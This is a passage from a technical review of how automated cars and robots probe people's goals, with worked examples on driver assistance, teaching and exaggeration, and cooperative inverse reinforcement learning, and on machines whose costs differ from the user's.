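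| Assistant's gain | Chance of identifying the driver correctly | Cost to the (1, 0) driver | Cost to the (0.5, 0.5) driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no probe) | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 83% | 2.41 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.41 | 0.87 |

Doubling the assistant's gain is more informative than switching it off, and it lowers both drivers' costs, while switching it off more than doubles them. But if the assistant's candidates were wrong and the driver disliked only its steering, doubling the gain would raise the driver's cost to 1.24. How much a probe disturbs a person can therefore depend on the goal it is meant to reveal.

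The problem is more serious in traffic. Braking in front of another car tests attention well because a distracted driver fails to slow down, but that failure can cause a crash. Sadigh and colleagues include collision avoidance in the task reward, but the car calculates that reward using its current estimate of the driver, which may be wrong. They chose λ by experiment and say further work must determine whether people accept being probed.

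A probe may also change what it measures. Sadigh and colleagues assume that the driver's state stays the same throughout the interaction, but a car edging into the lane might well make a distracted driver look up. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) makes a similar assumption. In its driving simulations, the information from probing improved the driver's experience compared with passive learning. The paper suggests that future machines could learn how people adapt.

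Stronger actions tend to be more informative, so a machine that only seeks information will move towards the strongest actions its designer allows. Suppose a leader takes action u_L and a noisily rational follower minimises (u_F + θu_L)² for an unknown θ. The follower's response is normally distributed with mean −θu_L and variance 1/(2β). The Fisher information, which measures how precisely one response can determine θ, is 2βu_L². One response to an action twice as large therefore provides as much information as four responses to the original action.

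An assistant can limit its probing by comparing the cost of each probe with the value of the information it could provide. In the example with the cyclist, the lowest expected cost without further information was 0.40. Knowing the driver's goal could reduce that to zero, so no probe that costs the driver more than 0.40 is worthwhile. Entropy does not measure this value, so the car of Sadigh and colleagues gets the same credit for resolving a question whether or not the answer affects its next manoeuvre.

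Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, estimated the most a planner could gain from inferring other drivers' intentions and aggressiveness when changing lanes on a motorway. They measured this limit as the difference in performance between a simulated planner that knew these traits for every driver and one that assumed all drivers were alike, and found that the difference was significant.

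### Teaching, exaggerating and concealing

These probing methods assume that people respond to what the machine does, but not to what it will learn from their response. A driver who knows that the assistant is learning might give a cyclist more room than they think necessary, to make their preference obvious. If the assistant treats that distance as the one the driver wants, it will give every later cyclist too much room.

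A driver may have a reason to exaggerate what they want, depending on how the assistant uses its estimate. Suppose the assistant estimates the driver's preferred position as g but is also designed to stay near the middle of the lane, so it minimises x² + (x − g)², where x is the car's position measured from the middle. It then holds the car at g/2. A driver who wants to be 0.3 m to the left and steers accordingly gets only 0.15 m, but can get 0.3 m by steering for a while as if they wanted 0.6 m. If the designer expects this and has the assistant halve its estimates, the driver has to pretend to want 1.2 m. Each further correction gives the driver a reason to exaggerate more, until the edge of the lane sets a limit. If the assistant minimises only (x − g)², the driver has no reason to exaggerate.

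A person may also benefit from hiding a preference. A driver who would otherwise brake for an automated car edging into their lane might hold their speed so that the car learns not to try it again. Such a bluff could be more useful the more one company's cars share what they learn. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores deception by the follower.

### When the machine shares the person's goal

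*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function. Both can see the state and each other's actions, so the robot can learn about the reward function from what the person does. The robot's goal is to increase the person's reward. If it infers that someone wants coffee, it should help them get coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

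The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts by treating all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind.

If people simply make what they value most, they make two staples when θ is below 0.5. A robot that sees two staples therefore estimates a mean θ of 0.25 and makes 90 more. For a person with θ = 0.49, the 92 staples are worth 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If this person makes one item of each kind, their two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each and the total value rises to 51. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

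A robot that took the mixed demonstration literally would conclude that θ was exactly 0.5. Its estimate of the person's preference would be wrong, but it would still make what the person wanted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once a robot can learn nothing more about a person's reward function, it should act on the mean of the reward functions it considers possible, which maximises expected reward. While it can still learn, an action with a lower immediate reward may be better if it reveals more. The model needs no separate weight for information, because the robot probes only when it expects the person to benefit. If the reward function includes the person's annoyance at being probed, the robot takes that into account too.

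Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate from one demonstration, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An expert demonstration went straight to the best location and stayed there, while an instructive one also visited other valuable places. The robot performed significantly better after the instructive demonstrations. An algorithm produced all the demonstrations, so the experiment shows that teaching can help but not that people teach this way. The researchers expect experienced users to teach this way, which would violate the assumption of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning that people demonstrate what is best for the task at hand.

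Computing the best joint strategy means planning with a hidden reward function, which soon takes a great deal of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the complexity by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. In their solutions to larger problems, the person again taught the robot, which interpreted the person's actions as teaching and achieved a higher reward.

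These solutions describe what the person and the machine could achieve if they agreed on a strategy in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both partners this way is clearly infeasible. Without an agreed strategy, a driver may try to teach an assistant that takes every movement literally, or drive normally with one that treats every movement as a lesson. The model also assumes that the person knows their own reward function and that it never changes.

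### When the machine has its own costs

In a noncooperative game, a machine may use what it learns about a person's goal to pursue its own. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, study a leader that chooses its actions partly to learn the follower's cost function and partly to reduce its own cost. They prove that with quadratic costs, the leader eventually finds the strategy that is best for itself given how the follower responds. In their simulations, active exploration helped the leader find that strategy faster. The leader's objective includes disturbance to the follower only if it affects the leader's own cost.

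An assistant that knows how much the driver minds being off the middle can use that knowledge to leave most of the effort to the driver. When the driver has weights (1, 0), for example, an assistant that halves its gain from 1 to 0.5 makes it best for the driver to raise theirs from 1 to 1.62. The car then returns to the middle 12% faster, and the assistant's total effort falls by 78%. This lowers the assistant's cost however it weighs offset against effort, but raises the driver's by 62%. An assistant that shared the driver's cost function would have no reason to make this change.

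In the simulations by Ascencio Trejo and colleagues, the person and the robot minimise the same mixture of error and effort, apart from a constant factor. By that measure, the extra human effort was worth it, because the robot's effort fell by much more. But the researchers chose the weights, so the shared cost function does not necessarily reflect the person's own preferences. A tired operator might have preferred the robot to do more.

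A machine that serves its user perfectly may still treat others badly. In the cooperative game, the machine gives the cyclist's safety only as much weight as the driver does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending their model to a robot that serves several people with competing objectives. The designer would then have to decide how much weight to give each person's objective.
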